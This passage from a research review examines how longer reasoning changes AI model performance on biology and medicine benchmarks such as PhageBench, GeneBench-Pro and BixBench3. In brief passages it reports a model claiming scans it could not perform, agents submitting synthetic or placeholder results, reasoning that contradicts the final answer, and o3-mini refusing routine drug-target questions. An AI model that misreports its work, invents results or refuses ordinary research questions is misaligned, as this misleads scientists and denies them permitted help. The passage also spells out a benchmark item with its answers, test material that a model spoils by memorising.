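Six models did every task twice, once answering directly and once reasoning step by step. The table shows the percentage of direct answers that were right and, in brackets, how much that percentage changed with reasoning.

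| Model | Phage or not | Contamination | Completeness | Lifestyle | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.0 (0.0) | 50.0 (+0.1) | 27.9 (−3.4) | 48.2 (+0.2) | 26.8 (+1.0) |
| LLaMA-4 | 51.8 (+1.5) | 51.3 (−1.8) | 25.6 (+1.5) | 50.6 (+3.9) | 27.8 (+0.8) |
| Qwen3-235b | 50.0 (+1.6) | 50.4 (−1.1) | 25.0 (+0.4) | 50.6 (+1.4) | 28.4 (+0.2) |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.5 (+2.3) | 51.4 (+2.8) | 36.6 (+6.5) | 50.5 (+1.0) | 29.2 (+6.1) |
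| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 (+0.6) | 56.4 (+2.4) | 30.2 (+1.9) | 58.2 (−0.8) | 64.6 (−2.1) |
| Qwen3-Max | 50.1 (+7.3) | 50.3 (+2.3) | 24.9 (+8.9) | 48.7 (+1.2) | 27.6 (+7.2) |

With this many questions, a change of less than about four points could easily be chance. Only five of the 30 changes are larger than that, and all five are gains by GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max. The first three models in the table have no special training in reasoning, and they stayed close to random guessing either way.

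Reasoning made only one model, Gemini 3 Flash, less accurate at predicting hosts. Hou and colleagues suggest that its immediate pattern recognition was more reliable than its written reasoning. That may be true, but the drop was only 25 questions out of 1,200, which is weak evidence that reasoning did any harm. The differences between models were much larger. Gemini 3 Flash predicted hosts far better without reasoning than GPT-5.2 did with it.

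The kind of evidence each task needs helps explain the pattern. To identify a phage or its host, a model can use overall features of the sequence, such as the share of G and C letters or the preferred codons (three-letter units that code for amino acids). Gemini 3 Flash often cited such features in its reasoning traces. It recognised 99.0% of phages but got only 10.0% of plasmids right, probably because plasmids share many features with phages. Reasoning at greater length about these features won't distinguish two sequences that share them.

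Reasoning is more useful for judging whether a phage genome is complete, because some complete genomes have the same sequence at both ends and a model can compare the ends step by step. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max improved clearly on this task with reasoning, although accuracy still fell as sequences approached 50,000 letters. Hou and colleagues propose telling the model to copy out the two ends and then compare them.

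To predict a phage's lifestyle, a model often needs to find one particular gene in tens of thousands of letters of DNA. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash correctly reasoned that the gene for integrase, an enzyme that inserts phage DNA into the host's genome, would indicate a temperate phage. It then wrote that repeated scans had found no such gene and concluded that the phage was virulent, but the gene was present. The model had no reliable way to carry out the scan it described. Language models also read DNA in multi-letter tokens that may not line up with genes or codons, which makes the search harder. A standard gene-finding program would probably help more here than a longer reasoning trace.

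### Answering without seeing the question

The options in PhageBench are balanced and reveal almost nothing about the answer, but the options in many exam questions contain clues. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the answer options without the question, and all 12 did better than random guessing. On ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options, GPT-5 got 55.7% right this way.

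The researchers tested each model on three general benchmarks, giving 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of these when the models were given the full question, and in 15 when they were given only the answer options, with smaller gains. Raising GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort from low to high lengthened its reasoning traces but increased its options-only accuracy only slightly.

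The reasoning traces suggest that the models sometimes did this by using a superficial cue. One question asked for an example of a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the cue no longer worked.

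More often, the models recalled facts about the options or tried to work out the missing question. When they guessed the question and then answered an ARC item correctly, their guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they answered wrongly. Working out a question from its options takes knowledge of the subject. A biologist who saw only the options "mitochondrion, ribosome, lysosome" could also infer something about the question.

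A high multiple-choice score in biology may therefore overstate how well a model can answer the same question without options. A scientist asking which protein a drug binds doesn't usually have four candidates that are certain to include the right one. But shortcuts based on the options probably explain little of the gain from raising a model's reasoning effort, because raising it hardly changed accuracy when models saw only the options. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, some models without reasoning did almost as well from the options alone as from the full question. Reasoning widened the gap between the two scores, so it was helping the models use the question.

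None of the three benchmarks is specific to biology, and shortcuts could be more common in some biology tests. Anyone who builds such a test can check for them by running it with and without the question at each effort level. The difference between the two scores shows how much the question contributed.

### Training models to reason about biological data

Developers can also train a model to reason about a particular kind of biological question. Bigaud, Cabeli and colleagues (2025) did this for drug discovery in *OwkinZero*. They built eight sets of multiple-choice questions, over 300,000 in total, from data on tumours, drugs and proteins. One question might ask which of two genes is more active inside a tumour than in the tissue around it, and another might ask which biological pathway a drug would affect most. They then trained two open Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning.

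The reward gave a response one point each for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format, using each formatting marker exactly once, choosing one of the listed options and choosing the correct one. The reward did not depend on whether the reasoning was correct or how long it was. The researchers considered this an advantage in biology, where experiments can provide right answers but experts have rarely written out the reasoning that leads to them.

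During training, the model answered each question ten times, and the method compared the ten rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose all ten responses have the right format and four give the correct answer. The correct ones have an advantage of about +1.2 and the wrong ones about −0.8, so training makes text like the correct responses more likely. If all ten are right or all ten are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

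The table shows the accuracy of the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, before and after training on a mixture of seven of the tasks.

| Task | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gene activity in different parts of a tumour | 71.0 | 99.7 |
| Gene activity in tumour and healthy tissue | 45.5 | 61.6 |
| Features of a gene in a given cancer | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| Activity of groups of genes across cancers | 66.4 | 89.4 |
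| Genes affected by blocking a drug target | 70.5 | 99.2 |
| Pathways affected by a drug | 46.1 | 79.7 |
| Suitability of a gene as a drug target | 62.7 | 76.0 |
| Binding sites on proteins (left out of training) | 70.0 | 55.5 |

Average accuracy rose from 60.3% to 76.8%. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 55.1%, partly because it refused to answer many questions about drug targets and the researchers counted refusals as wrong. Excluding that task, it averaged about 61%, still well below the trained model.

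These gains come from training, and it isn't clear how much the longer reasoning contributed, because Bigaud and colleagues did not vary its length separately. To distinguish the two effects, they would need to test the model with and without reasoning, both before and after training. If the trained model did nearly as well without reasoning, training would mostly have taught it general patterns in the answers.

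There are some signs that this happened. Existing models trained to reason about mathematics and code had no clear advantage on these tasks. After training on the mixture of tasks, the models' reasoning agreed less often with their final answers. In one example, the reasoning concluded that the answer was "B, No", but the model answered A. Accuracy also fell by 14.5 points on the task left out of training, which would not be expected if biological reasoning had improved in general.

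The scores of over 99% are also somewhat suspicious, because gene activity data are noisy and the test questions used genes or gene–cancer pairs that were not in the training questions. A model could still score this high if the wrong options differ from the right ones in some simple way. In the tumour-region task, the right answers were genes with extreme differences in activity, while the wrong ones could include genes that are barely active anywhere. A model might then learn to choose the gene that is more often active, without learning much about tumours. This is only a possibility, but researchers could easily test it by removing the name of the cancer from the questions.

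More recent work makes this concern more serious. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) describes a growing number of reasoning models for DNA, RNA, proteins and the effects of drugs on cells. Some learn first from example reasoning traces and then through the same kind of reinforcement learning. *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* (2026) examined six biological reasoning models and found that they could score highly while making little use of the biological data they received. When further training raised accuracy, this did not mean that the models were using the data more. In some cases, a simple statistical method could predict the answer from the data given to the model, but this did not show that the language model could use the data.

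A trained model therefore needs to do more than give a correct answer with a plausible explanation. If someone replaces the DNA sequence with an unrelated one and the answer stays the same, the explanation was probably not based on the sequence. *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* proposes rewarding models during training for responding correctly to such changes. *BioAlchemy* addresses a different weakness by generating training questions from the biology literature and matching their topics to those of current research.

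### Longer traces and repeated attempts in medicine

*Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared sequential and parallel scaling on medical questions. It is the closest evidence available, because no study of its size has made the same comparison on biology questions. It tested only open models, using five sets of text questions, with over 5,500 questions in total, and two sets with medical images.

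The researchers first raised the maximum number of tokens a model could write. Models without reasoning training usually stopped after 500 to 1,000 tokens, so a higher limit made no difference. Reasoning models gained little on PubMedQA, where the model reads a research abstract and answers "yes", "no" or "maybe". On harder exam questions and clinical calculations, many reasoning models wrote more and got more answers right. Part of this gain could come from having enough room to finish reasoning, because the researchers forced an answer from any model that reached its limit.

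Training on medical text helped with medical exam questions but not with calculations, where general models usually did better. Biology models trained heavily on genes but little on calculation might show a similar trade-off.

The researchers then compared sequential and parallel scaling in two medical reasoning models, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B and m1-7B. For sequential scaling, they let the model write up to 512 tokens, then added "wait" to prompt it to revise and continue. For parallel scaling, they used a vote that favoured short reasoning. Each answer's score was the number of attempts that gave it, divided by the logarithm of their average length. For example, an answer from three attempts averaging 500 tokens scores 3/ln 500, or 0.48. An answer from two attempts averaging 50 tokens scores 2/ln 50, or 0.51, and would win despite having fewer votes. The parallel scaling results therefore depend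 partly on how the vote favours short reasoning.

On PubMedQA, more rounds of revision made both m1 and HuatuoGPT-o1 less accurate, and separate attempts in parallel worked better. With more revision, m1 reached the right answer at some point on more questions but gave it as the final answer on fewer. On medical licensing questions, which are of medium difficulty, m1 did best with an even mix of revision and separate attempts, while HuatuoGPT-o1 gained little from revision. On the hardest exam questions, m1 did best with revision alone, and HuatuoGPT-o1 did about equally well with every method. For calculations, both models did best with one long, uninterrupted reasoning trace.

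Oh and colleagues conclude that parallel scaling works better on easy questions and longer reasoning works better on hard ones. This is plausible, but their tests differed in more than difficulty. PubMedQA supplies the evidence in the prompt, while the exam questions rely more on what the model has learned. The head-to-head comparison also used only two small models, which responded differently to the same methods. For a new biology task, trying both methods on a sample of questions with known answers would be safer than choosing one by how hard the task looks. Parallel scaling can also save time because separate attempts can run at once, while each revision has to wait for the one before it.

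On questions with images, most models gained little from a larger token budget. One model, QVQ, sometimes responded that it couldn't see the image. QVQ did better on a supposedly harder test because the text of those questions contained more clues.

Finally, in some prompts, the researchers included a comment from another doctor recommending a wrong answer. The comment usually lowered accuracy, especially when it came from an "expert" rather than a "novice". Extra test-time compute brought accuracy back to about its normal level on the licensing questions, but not on the hardest questions, even with 16 times the usual token budget or the best mix of revision and separate attempts. A biologist who wants an independent opinion on a difficult question is therefore better off leaving their own guess out of the prompt.

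## Effects on multi-step analysis of biological data

Someone analysing a biological dataset has to decide which samples to trust, how to correct for differences between batches and which statistical model suits the way the data were generated, then check whether the result makes sense. An early mistake can invalidate the later steps. An AI agent doing this work usually has most of the information it needs in the data files, so its performance is limited largely by compute. Longer reasoning should therefore help more here than it does with recalling facts or reading raw DNA.

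The best evidence on how longer reasoning affects multi-step analysis comes from GeneBench-Pro, a set of 129 analysis problems that OpenAI announced in June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol passes nearly eight times as often with its reasoning effort set to "max" as with it set to "none", but even at "max" it fails more than two-thirds of the time.

### How GeneBench-Pro tests an analysis

Li and Ho designed the problems to test whether an agent can choose the right analysis as well as carry it out. The agent receives a few data files, a short description of the experiment and a quantity to estimate, such as how strongly a genetic variant affects the amount of a protein. The prompt doesn't say which method to use. The agent can run Python, R and standard genetics software, but it has no internet access, so it can't look up a published answer.

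Each problem has between 3 and 13 decision points, with a median of 6, where a plausible wrong choice changes the final answer. A program grades each attempt, which passes only if every graded value is right or within a set tolerance. Li and Ho ran most models ten times on each problem, and Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's pro modes five times. They estimate that a typical problem would take a human expert 10 to 40 hours.

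Analyses of real data are hard to grade because analysts can make different but equally defensible choices, and these differences add up over a long analysis. Suppose that at each step, one analyst in five would make a defensible choice that differs from the answer key. After six steps, only 0.8⁶, or 26%, of the analysts would still match the key, although none had made a mistake. A low pass rate on such a benchmark would therefore be weak evidence of low skill.

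Li and Ho avoid this by simulating the data, so they know every relationship and flaw in the files. The graded answer is the result a correct analysis gets from the files the agent can see. This usually differs from the number they fed into the simulation, because chance makes any sample differ a little from the process that produced it. If they simulate a population with 10% carriers and 11.2% of the people in the file happen to be carriers, an agent should not fail for reporting 11.2%.

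Writing a correct answer key is still difficult. Eleven outside experts reviewed 84 candidate problems, and their comments led Li and Ho to withdraw two and correct others. One problem was supposed to use LD score regression, a standard method in statistical genetics, but a reviewer found that the answer key came from a different calculation. In another, the grader would have rejected a defensible way of handling uncertain ancestry. No outside expert reviewed the other 47 problems in the final set, so similar errors may remain there. If so, they don't seem common enough to make those problems look hard, since Sol passed 34.1% of its attempts on them at max effort, compared with 25.7% on the reviewed problems. However, Li and Ho did not choose the problems for review at random.

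Li and Ho acknowledge that the simulated files also lack the scale, documentation gaps and study-specific irregularities of real datasets. Every problem has an answer that the data can support, whereas in real research the data sometimes can't settle the question. GeneBench-Pro therefore doesn't test whether an agent would recognise such cases.

### A carrier-screening problem

One problem concerns a fictional gene, DRX1, that causes a recessive disease. A child can have the disease only if both parents carry a faulty copy of the gene, and then the probability is one in four. The agent has to estimate how likely a person of African ancestry is to be a carrier despite a negative screening test, and the risk of an affected pregnancy with a partner from a given list.

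A negative test never removes the risk entirely, because the test misses some carriers. If *c* is the share of carriers in the group, *s* the share of carriers that the test detects and *f* the share of non-carriers it wrongly flags, then

remaining risk = c(1 − s) / [c(1 − s) + (1 − c)(1 − f)].

The chance that someone is a carrier despite a negative result depends heavily on *s*, the share of carriers the test detects. Suppose that 10% of the group are carriers and the test never flags a non-carrier. The remaining risk after a negative result is about 0.6% if the test detects 95% of carriers, and 3.7% if it detects 65%.

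The agent receives five tables and can make mistakes at several points in the analysis. The tables list the people screened, the possible partners, control samples of known status, the sites in the gene that the test examines, and the raw measurements.

The agent first has to work out who is a carrier. Some apparent deletions in the measurements come from similar DNA elsewhere in the genome, and the agent should exclude these. Two genetic markers on the same copy of the chromosome can be signs of one inherited variant, so the agent should count them once, but it should count markers on opposite copies separately. If it treats every suspicious row of data as a carrier, it will get the wrong frequency.

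The control samples then show that the test is poor at detecting one kind of deletion in people of African ancestry. An agent that pools all the controls gets an average detection rate, which hides this weakness and makes a negative result look more reassuring than it is.

Finally, only some of the possible partners have test results, and those partners are not typical of the list. Averaging over the tested partners is easier, but the prompt specifies the whole list, so the agent needs to use the results to estimate the frequency among all possible partners.

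The correct remaining risk is 0.0396 and the correct risk of an affected pregnancy is 0.00277, so about 28% of the partners are carriers (0.0396 × 0.28 × ¼ ≈ 0.00277). An agent whose one mistake was using only the tested partners would get three of the five requested numbers right and still fail. All of these mistakes would produce believable probabilities without causing an error message.

### Pass rates at different effort levels

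The table shows how GPT-5.6 Sol did at each reasoning effort. The token counts include the reasoning trace and the visible responses.

| Effort | Average tokens | Pass rate (%) | 95% confidence interval | Problems with no passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,400 | 3.7 | 1.9–5.9 | 82.2 |
| Low | 5,600 | 14.4 | 10.1–19.0 | 58.9 |
| Medium | 14,400 | 22.5 | 16.9–28.4 | 53.5 |
| High | 19,500 | 24.4 | 18.5–30.5 | 51.9 |
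| Xhigh | 25,700 | 26.8 | 20.7–33.2 | 50.4 |
| Max | 33,200 | 28.7 | 22.5–35.1 | 45.7 |

Three-quarters of the 25-point gain comes by medium effort. Going from medium to max adds less, but it is also a smaller proportional increase in tokens. Max uses only 2.3 times as many tokens as medium, while medium uses about ten times as many as none. The gain per doubling of tokens is fairly steady, at 5 to 6 points between none and low, between low and medium, and between medium and max. Each further point therefore takes more tokens than the last, but the gain hasn't leveled off by max.

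The confidence intervals for medium and max effort overlap. That is weak evidence against a real gain, because most of their width comes from differences between problems, and Sol was tested on the same problems at both settings. Results for other models are stronger evidence that more effort helps. Li and Ho tested six GPT models at five or six effort levels each, and the pass rate rose at all 27 steps from one level to the next.

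Medium effort doesn't always give most of the benefit. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna achieved only a quarter of its total gain by medium effort. Its largest improvement, from 10.8% to 16.5%, came between xhigh and max, as its token use more than doubled to 118,200. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 4.3% of its attempts at both low and medium effort but 16.0% at max. Anyone choosing a setting for this kind of work needs to test it on the model they plan to use.

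The highest setting can be worth paying for even when it improves results only slightly. OpenAI estimates that running a model on one problem costs several dollars, while an expert's time costs thousands, so an extra 6 points for Sol is cheap. Checking the answers costs more, because more than two-thirds of Sol's answers are wrong even at max, and the wrong answers look much like the correct ones.

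These results don't show how much of the gain came from reasoning itself. The software and data were the same at every effort level, and Li and Ho set no time limit of their own that would have cut off longer runs. But an agent at high effort may also run more analyses. Sun and colleagues found that higher effort led to more model calls in software tasks. Some of the improvement may therefore come from plotting the data again and seeing something new.

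### Better models compared with longer reasoning

Sol's nearly sixfold lead over GPT-5.2 at their highest effort levels understates the difference between the models, because GPT-5.2 reasoned for longer. The next table compares four models at the effort levels where they used about the same number of tokens.

| Model and effort | Average tokens | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, medium | 18,100 | 2.4 |
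| GPT-5.4, medium | 18,600 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 19,800 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 19,500 | 24.4 |

With similar amounts of reasoning, Sol passes ten times as often as GPT-5.2. Most of this gap appears only with reasoning. Without it, Sol passes 3.7% of its attempts and GPT-5.2 passes 0.5%. Going from no reasoning to the amounts in the table added about 2 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 21 for Sol. Sol, the newer model, does better mainly because it gains much more from each token it writes. The effect of longer reasoning on data analysis therefore depends on the model, and would have looked very small if only GPT-5.2 had been tested.

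OpenAI wrote this benchmark and sells the model that leads it. It used GPT models to test and harden the problems during development, and suspected that this might have biased the set against GPT models. However, it found that competing models at best matched the GPT model available when they were released. This doesn't rule out bias in either direction. Keeping problems that GPT models get wrong would lower their scores, while problems written with help from AI systems could suit the way those systems approach an analysis. Any such bias would most affect comparisons between companies' models. It would affect the effort curve less, because the curve compares a model with itself on the same problems.

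Li and Ho gave Artificial Analysis 50 unpublished problems for independent testing, favouring relatively difficult ones. At max effort, Sol's pass rate is 16.3% on those 50 problems, compared with 28.7% on the full set. A later model that scores 20% in Artificial Analysis' tests would therefore have beaten Sol, even though 20% is lower than Sol's score on the full set. Sol's pass rate rises with effort in a similar way on this subset, from 3.4% at none to 12.0% at medium. The absolute scores will date quickly. In June, OpenAI expected that models might saturate the benchmark by the end of 2026.

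Repeated attempts could in principle also raise the score. Sol at max solved 54.3% of the problems at least once in ten attempts, almost twice its average pass rate. Someone without the answer key would have to choose among those attempts, for example by taking the most common answer. That would be fairly reliable only on the 30.2% of problems that Sol solved at least half the time, though it might also give the right answer on a few others where the wrong answers were all different. The pro modes helped the weaker models most, with GPT-5.6 Luna rising from 16.5% to 23.6% and Sol from 28.7% to 31.5%.

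### How errors build up over several decisions

A model can have a low pass rate on a long problem even if it does quite well on the individual steps. Suppose a problem has six decision points and the model gets each one right with probability *q*, independently of the others. It then passes with probability *q*⁶.

On these assumptions, Sol's pass rate of 3.7% at no effort means that it makes about 58% of its decisions correctly, because 0.58⁶ is close to 0.037. Its 28.7% at max corresponds to about 81%. Accuracy per decision therefore rises by less than half, while the pass rate rises nearly eightfold. To pass half the time, the model would need to get 89% of its decisions right, and to pass 90% of the time, about 98%. At 81% per decision, it would pass more than half of the problems with three decision points but only about 7% of those with thirteen.

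GeneBench-Pro's own results show that the assumptions in this illustration are wrong. If every problem had six independent decisions, each with an 81% chance of being right, Sol would have a 28.7% chance of passing on each attempt. It would then have a 0.713¹⁰, or about 3%, chance of failing all ten attempts at a problem, which would happen on about four of the 129 problems. Sol actually failed all ten attempts on 59 problems and passed at least half the time on 39 others. Differences in the number of decisions would explain some of this spread, but far from all of it.

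It is more realistic to assume that many problems contain at least one decision that Sol nearly always gets wrong, and that on others it usually gets every decision right. Decisions within a problem are probably also linked. For example, an agent that understands how the DRX1 test works is more likely to handle both the carrier counts and the detection rates correctly. Li and Ho did not break down pass rates by number of decision points, so the rate at which errors build up has not been measured. They did check that agents' failures on each problem were spread over several decision points, which makes it less likely that a problem has one hard step and several trivial ones.

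Running an agent several times and taking a vote would remove many independent slips, because they differ between attempts, but it would not fix a decision that the model gets wrong every time. More reasoning does help with some of these problems, since the number that Sol never solved fell from 106 with reasoning set to none to 69 at medium and 59 at max.

### Noticing a problem and acting on it

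Li and Ho read the explanations that models gave with their answers and found a recurring failure. The model finds something odd in the data, treats it as a minor data-cleaning problem, and continues with its planned analysis, even though the oddity meant that it should have chosen a different one.

In one problem, the agent has to estimate how a drug affects the outcomes of patients who start it at different times. A measurement that changes over time, such as a blood marker, influences who starts treatment, and the treatment then changes the marker. GPT-5.5 counted patients as treated only after they had started the drug and allowed 90 days for it to work, but it used a standard survival model, which can't handle this loop between the treatment and the marker. GPT-5.6 Sol handled the timing the same way, left out 818 patients who were already taking the drug, and gave each remaining patient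 a weight based on how likely someone with their current marker was to start treatment. This weighting is an established way to handle such loops.

Another problem concerns the effect of a genetic variant on the level of a protein. The instrument measures six fragments of the protein, called peptides, and an analyst would normally average them. Both models discarded four faulty calibration runs and corrected for differences between sample plates. GPT-5.5 then averaged all six peptides. Sol first checked how each peptide varied with the number of copies of the variant. Two differed from the rest, which suggested that the variant was interfering with the measurement, so Sol averaged only the other four.

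Li and Ho argue that stronger models are better mainly at turning an observation into a change of method. The examples fit that account fairly well, but they come from selected runs, and a model's explanation of its analysis may be incomplete. In the peptide problem, the part of GPT-5.5's explanation that Li and Ho quote mentions the faulty runs but not the two odd peptides. GPT-5.5 may never have looked at the peptides separately, in which case it failed to notice the problem. Lex Flagel, a data scientist who reviewed some of the problems, told OpenAI that most of the agents seemed to fail on discrepancies in the data, such as swapped ancestry labels, and that they "aren't cautious enough about data issues".

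The examples also compare two models, so they can't show that longer reasoning closes the gap, though it plausibly could. With more tokens, an agent can work out what a strange pattern implies for the rest of the analysis and start again if necessary. But it can also use them to defend its original plan, or drift towards spurious correlations, as some models did when predicting students' grades. For the six GPT models, the benefits outweighed any such harm on GeneBench-Pro, since every increase in effort raised their pass rates. To see why, a researcher could run the same model at each effort level and count how often it mentioned a planted warning sign and how often it then changed its method. If longer reasoning mainly helps agents notice warning signs, prompting them to run a fixed list of data checks might give much of the benefit with fewer tokens, but the list would help less if longer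 reasoning mainly helps them act on what they notice.

GeneBench-Pro could exaggerate the value of acting on every oddity in a dataset. Li and Ho planted the irregularities, many of them because they change the answer. Real datasets contain many strange features that don't affect the answer, and an agent that redesigned its analysis in response to each one would waste effort and might introduce new errors.

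### Rebuilding published studies from raw data

Unlike GeneBench-Pro, *BixBench3* (Koch, 2026) uses real data and specifies which methods the agent should use. Koch works at Edison, a company that builds AI agents for research. Each of the 20 tasks comes from a published study in computational biology. The agent receives the study's raw data, 67 gigabytes on average, with a research objective and a general plan of the analyses. It must produce 4 to 14 outputs, such as a table of each gene's activity in each sample. A program compares these with the published versions, and the score is the share reproduced faithfully.

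Of the thirteen models that attempted the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score (0.48), followed by Kimi K3 (0.47), then GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 (both 0.46). Differences this small mean little because each model had only one graded attempt per task. Models with similar averages often succeeded on different tasks. For example, on a study of gene regulation in fruit flies, GLM 5.2 scored 0.5 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.25, although their overall averages differed by only 0.02.

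The top models nearly tie on BixBench3, but on GeneBench-Pro Sol passed 28.7% of its attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 16.0% and GLM 5.2 passed 4.6%. One possible explanation is that these models are about equally good at carrying out an analysis but differ in how well they choose one. OpenAI makes the related suggestion that open models such as GLM are more specialised for coding than for broader reasoning. Grading also contributes to the difference, because BixBench3 gives credit for each output, while GeneBench-Pro's all-or-nothing grading magnifies differences between models. By the earlier six-decision calculation, pass rates of 4.6% and 28.7% would correspond to getting about 60% and 81% of decisions right, a much smaller relative gap.

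Scores fell as the analyses got deeper. Across all 13 models, outputs that came directly from the raw data averaged 0.30, and those that needed three or more stages of analysis averaged 0.24. If every stage were as hard as the first and failures were independent, three-stage outputs would score only about 0.3³, or 0.03. Agents that got the first stage right therefore seem to have got most of the later ones right too. Small errors may also leave some later outputs unchanged, since a list of affected biological pathways can stay the same when a few gene measurements change. The comparison is rough because the outputs at each depth come from different mixtures of tasks.

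This suggests that many BixBench3 runs went wrong early or failed altogether, and Koch's review of the failures supports this. A language model read the records of each run and labelled what had gone wrong. In the lowest-scoring quarter of runs, agents quit early about twice as often as in the full set and got stuck repeating failed commands 2.2 times as often. They were also more likely to have trouble setting up their software, use incomplete data and submit synthetic or placeholder results. Among the 65 highest-scoring runs, only one ended early and none got stuck in a loop. The labelling model could see the grades, which may have led it to find more faults in low-scoring runs. But quitting and looping are fairly obvious in a record of commands, so the general pattern is probably right.

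Placeholder results are the most worrying of these failures for a scientist because a table of invented values in the right format could pass unnoticed into the next stage of the analysis, whereas an agent that quits leaves an obvious gap. BixBench3 catches such a table by comparing it with published results, which a scientist with new data does not have.

Koch reports that attempts took an average of 6.8 hours, cost $43 and processed 102 million tokens. The largest lasted a full day, cost $525 and processed 1.07 billion tokens. These token counts aren't comparable with GeneBench-Pro's, which cover only what a model wrote. An agent rereads its accumulated context on every turn, and for most of the models in BixBench3, about 96% of the input was text already stored from earlier turns. A large total may therefore reflect many turns rather than long reasoning.

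More expensive models generally scored higher, but with large exceptions. Kimi K3 came within 0.01 of Sol at less than half the cost. Koch did not test any model at several effort levels, so these results can't show whether longer reasoning would help with study-sized tasks. They show that an agent can use a lot of compute without making progress, for example by retrying the same command. When an agent fails because of a broken software installation or a file too large to load, it needs a different approach more than longer reasoning.

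BixBench3's answer key is also less certain than GeneBench-Pro's, because any errors in the published studies carry over into it. BixBench3 prescribes the methods, which makes it fairer to mark an agent wrong for getting a different result but removes many of the choices that make GeneBench-Pro hard.

### Models trained for the life sciences

Additional training in biology could reduce the amount of reasoning an analysis needs. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 belongs to a series of life-science research models that OpenAI launched with *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). It is a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI trained further, so the comparison between the two is fairly close. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* reports that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 21.6% on the original GeneBench, compared with 20.4% for GPT-5.5, and used 31% fewer tokens.

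The original GeneBench had 103 problems, so a difference of 1.2 points is about one problem and could easily be chance. On its product page, OpenAI advertises a 53.7% increase in performance per token on GeneBench, most of which comes from shorter output. Using 31% fewer tokens at the same accuracy would by itself raise performance per token by 45%.

A model with more specialist training may recognise the right method sooner and spend less effort on wrong ones. The published scores can't confirm this explanation, but they show that a model can write substantially less and perform about as well or better. The length of a reasoning trace is therefore a poor guide to the quality of an analysis when models differ in training, even if they share the same starting point.

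Scores on the two versions of the benchmark aren't directly comparable. For GeneBench-Pro, Li and Ho redesigned 54 of the original problems to make them harder, removed three and added 29. GPT-5.5's best score on GeneBench-Pro is 12.0%, compared with 20.4% on the original. GPT-Rosalind's 21.6% on the original therefore does not put it close to Sol's 28.7% on GeneBench-Pro. GPT-Rosalind is also no longer the newest model in its series. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published at the end of October, also covers genomics and quantitative biology.

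## Effects on reading laboratory evidence and choosing experiments

The agents in GeneBench-Pro and BixBench3 start from data files, but much laboratory evidence begins as an image or an instrument's output, such as the bands on a gel or the colonies on a plate. A scientist has to read this evidence correctly before analyzing it, and then decide which experiment to run next. Longer reasoning may not prevent mistakes at either step, because a model that misreads a band will reason from a false observation. Even if it reads every band correctly, it may lack the judgment to pick the experiment that would settle the question.

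Few researchers have tested the same model at different effort levels on this kind of work. The most detailed comparison uses everyday pictures instead of laboratory ones.

### Visual perception at different effort levels

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that most people find easy. Some use only text, such as putting a list in order, and others need an image, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four closely related ones, and the models answered each question six times without tools.

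The main measure estimates how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, for a total of 16 right answers. This magnifies small differences in accuracy. If the answers were independent, a model that is right 95% of the time would have a 44% chance of getting all 16 right, and one that is right 98% of the time would have a 72% chance.

The table shows how much 18 models gained on this measure, on average, between low effort and the highest effort tested.

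| Kind of question | Families | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 2 | 29.7 |
| Following strict constraints | 13 | 28.5 |
| Applying rules to symbols | 8 | 26.2 |
| Reading text and symbols in images | 11 | 5.7 |
| Reading charts and graphs | 7 | 5.0 |
| Identifying colours | 10 | 4.9 |
| Following arrows and pointers | 11 | 2.0 |
| Counting objects | 12 | 1.9 |

Longer reasoning raises scores by an average of about 4 points across all 51 families of visual questions, compared with 23 points for questions on mathematics and symbols. The models still had plenty of room to improve on the visual questions. Going from low to high effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's average reasoning from 29 tokens to 6,616. Its score on mathematics and symbols rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but on visual questions it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

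The models varied widely around the average. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 20 points on visual questions, while eight of the 18 models scored lower at high effort than at low. Most of those drops are small enough to be due to chance. The largest drop was 14 points, for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which used 23 times as many tokens at its higher setting.

Switching reasoning on can raise scores more than extending it, as it did with factual questions. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 14.9% on visual questions with no reasoning tokens, 30.5% at low effort and 29.2% at high effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5's large gain might have a similar cause, since it averaged only 32 reasoning tokens at low effort. But Gemini 4 Carbon used about as few and gained very little, so this can't be the whole explanation.

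Kelly and colleagues used another AI model to classify the wrong answers, and it attributed 73% of them to visual perception. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects. About 40% of the failed cases were near misses, such as a count that was off by one, and 16% involved partly hidden objects. Overlapping colonies on a culture plate could cause the same kind of mistake, as could matching a faint band to the size markers at the edge of a gel. Near misses look reasonable, so they are hard to catch, particularly for a novice who relies on the model at the bench.

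These results can't be used to estimate an error rate for laboratory images, because Gemini generated most of the pictures and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. But models were also consistently weak on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 short questions about images that people can read easily.

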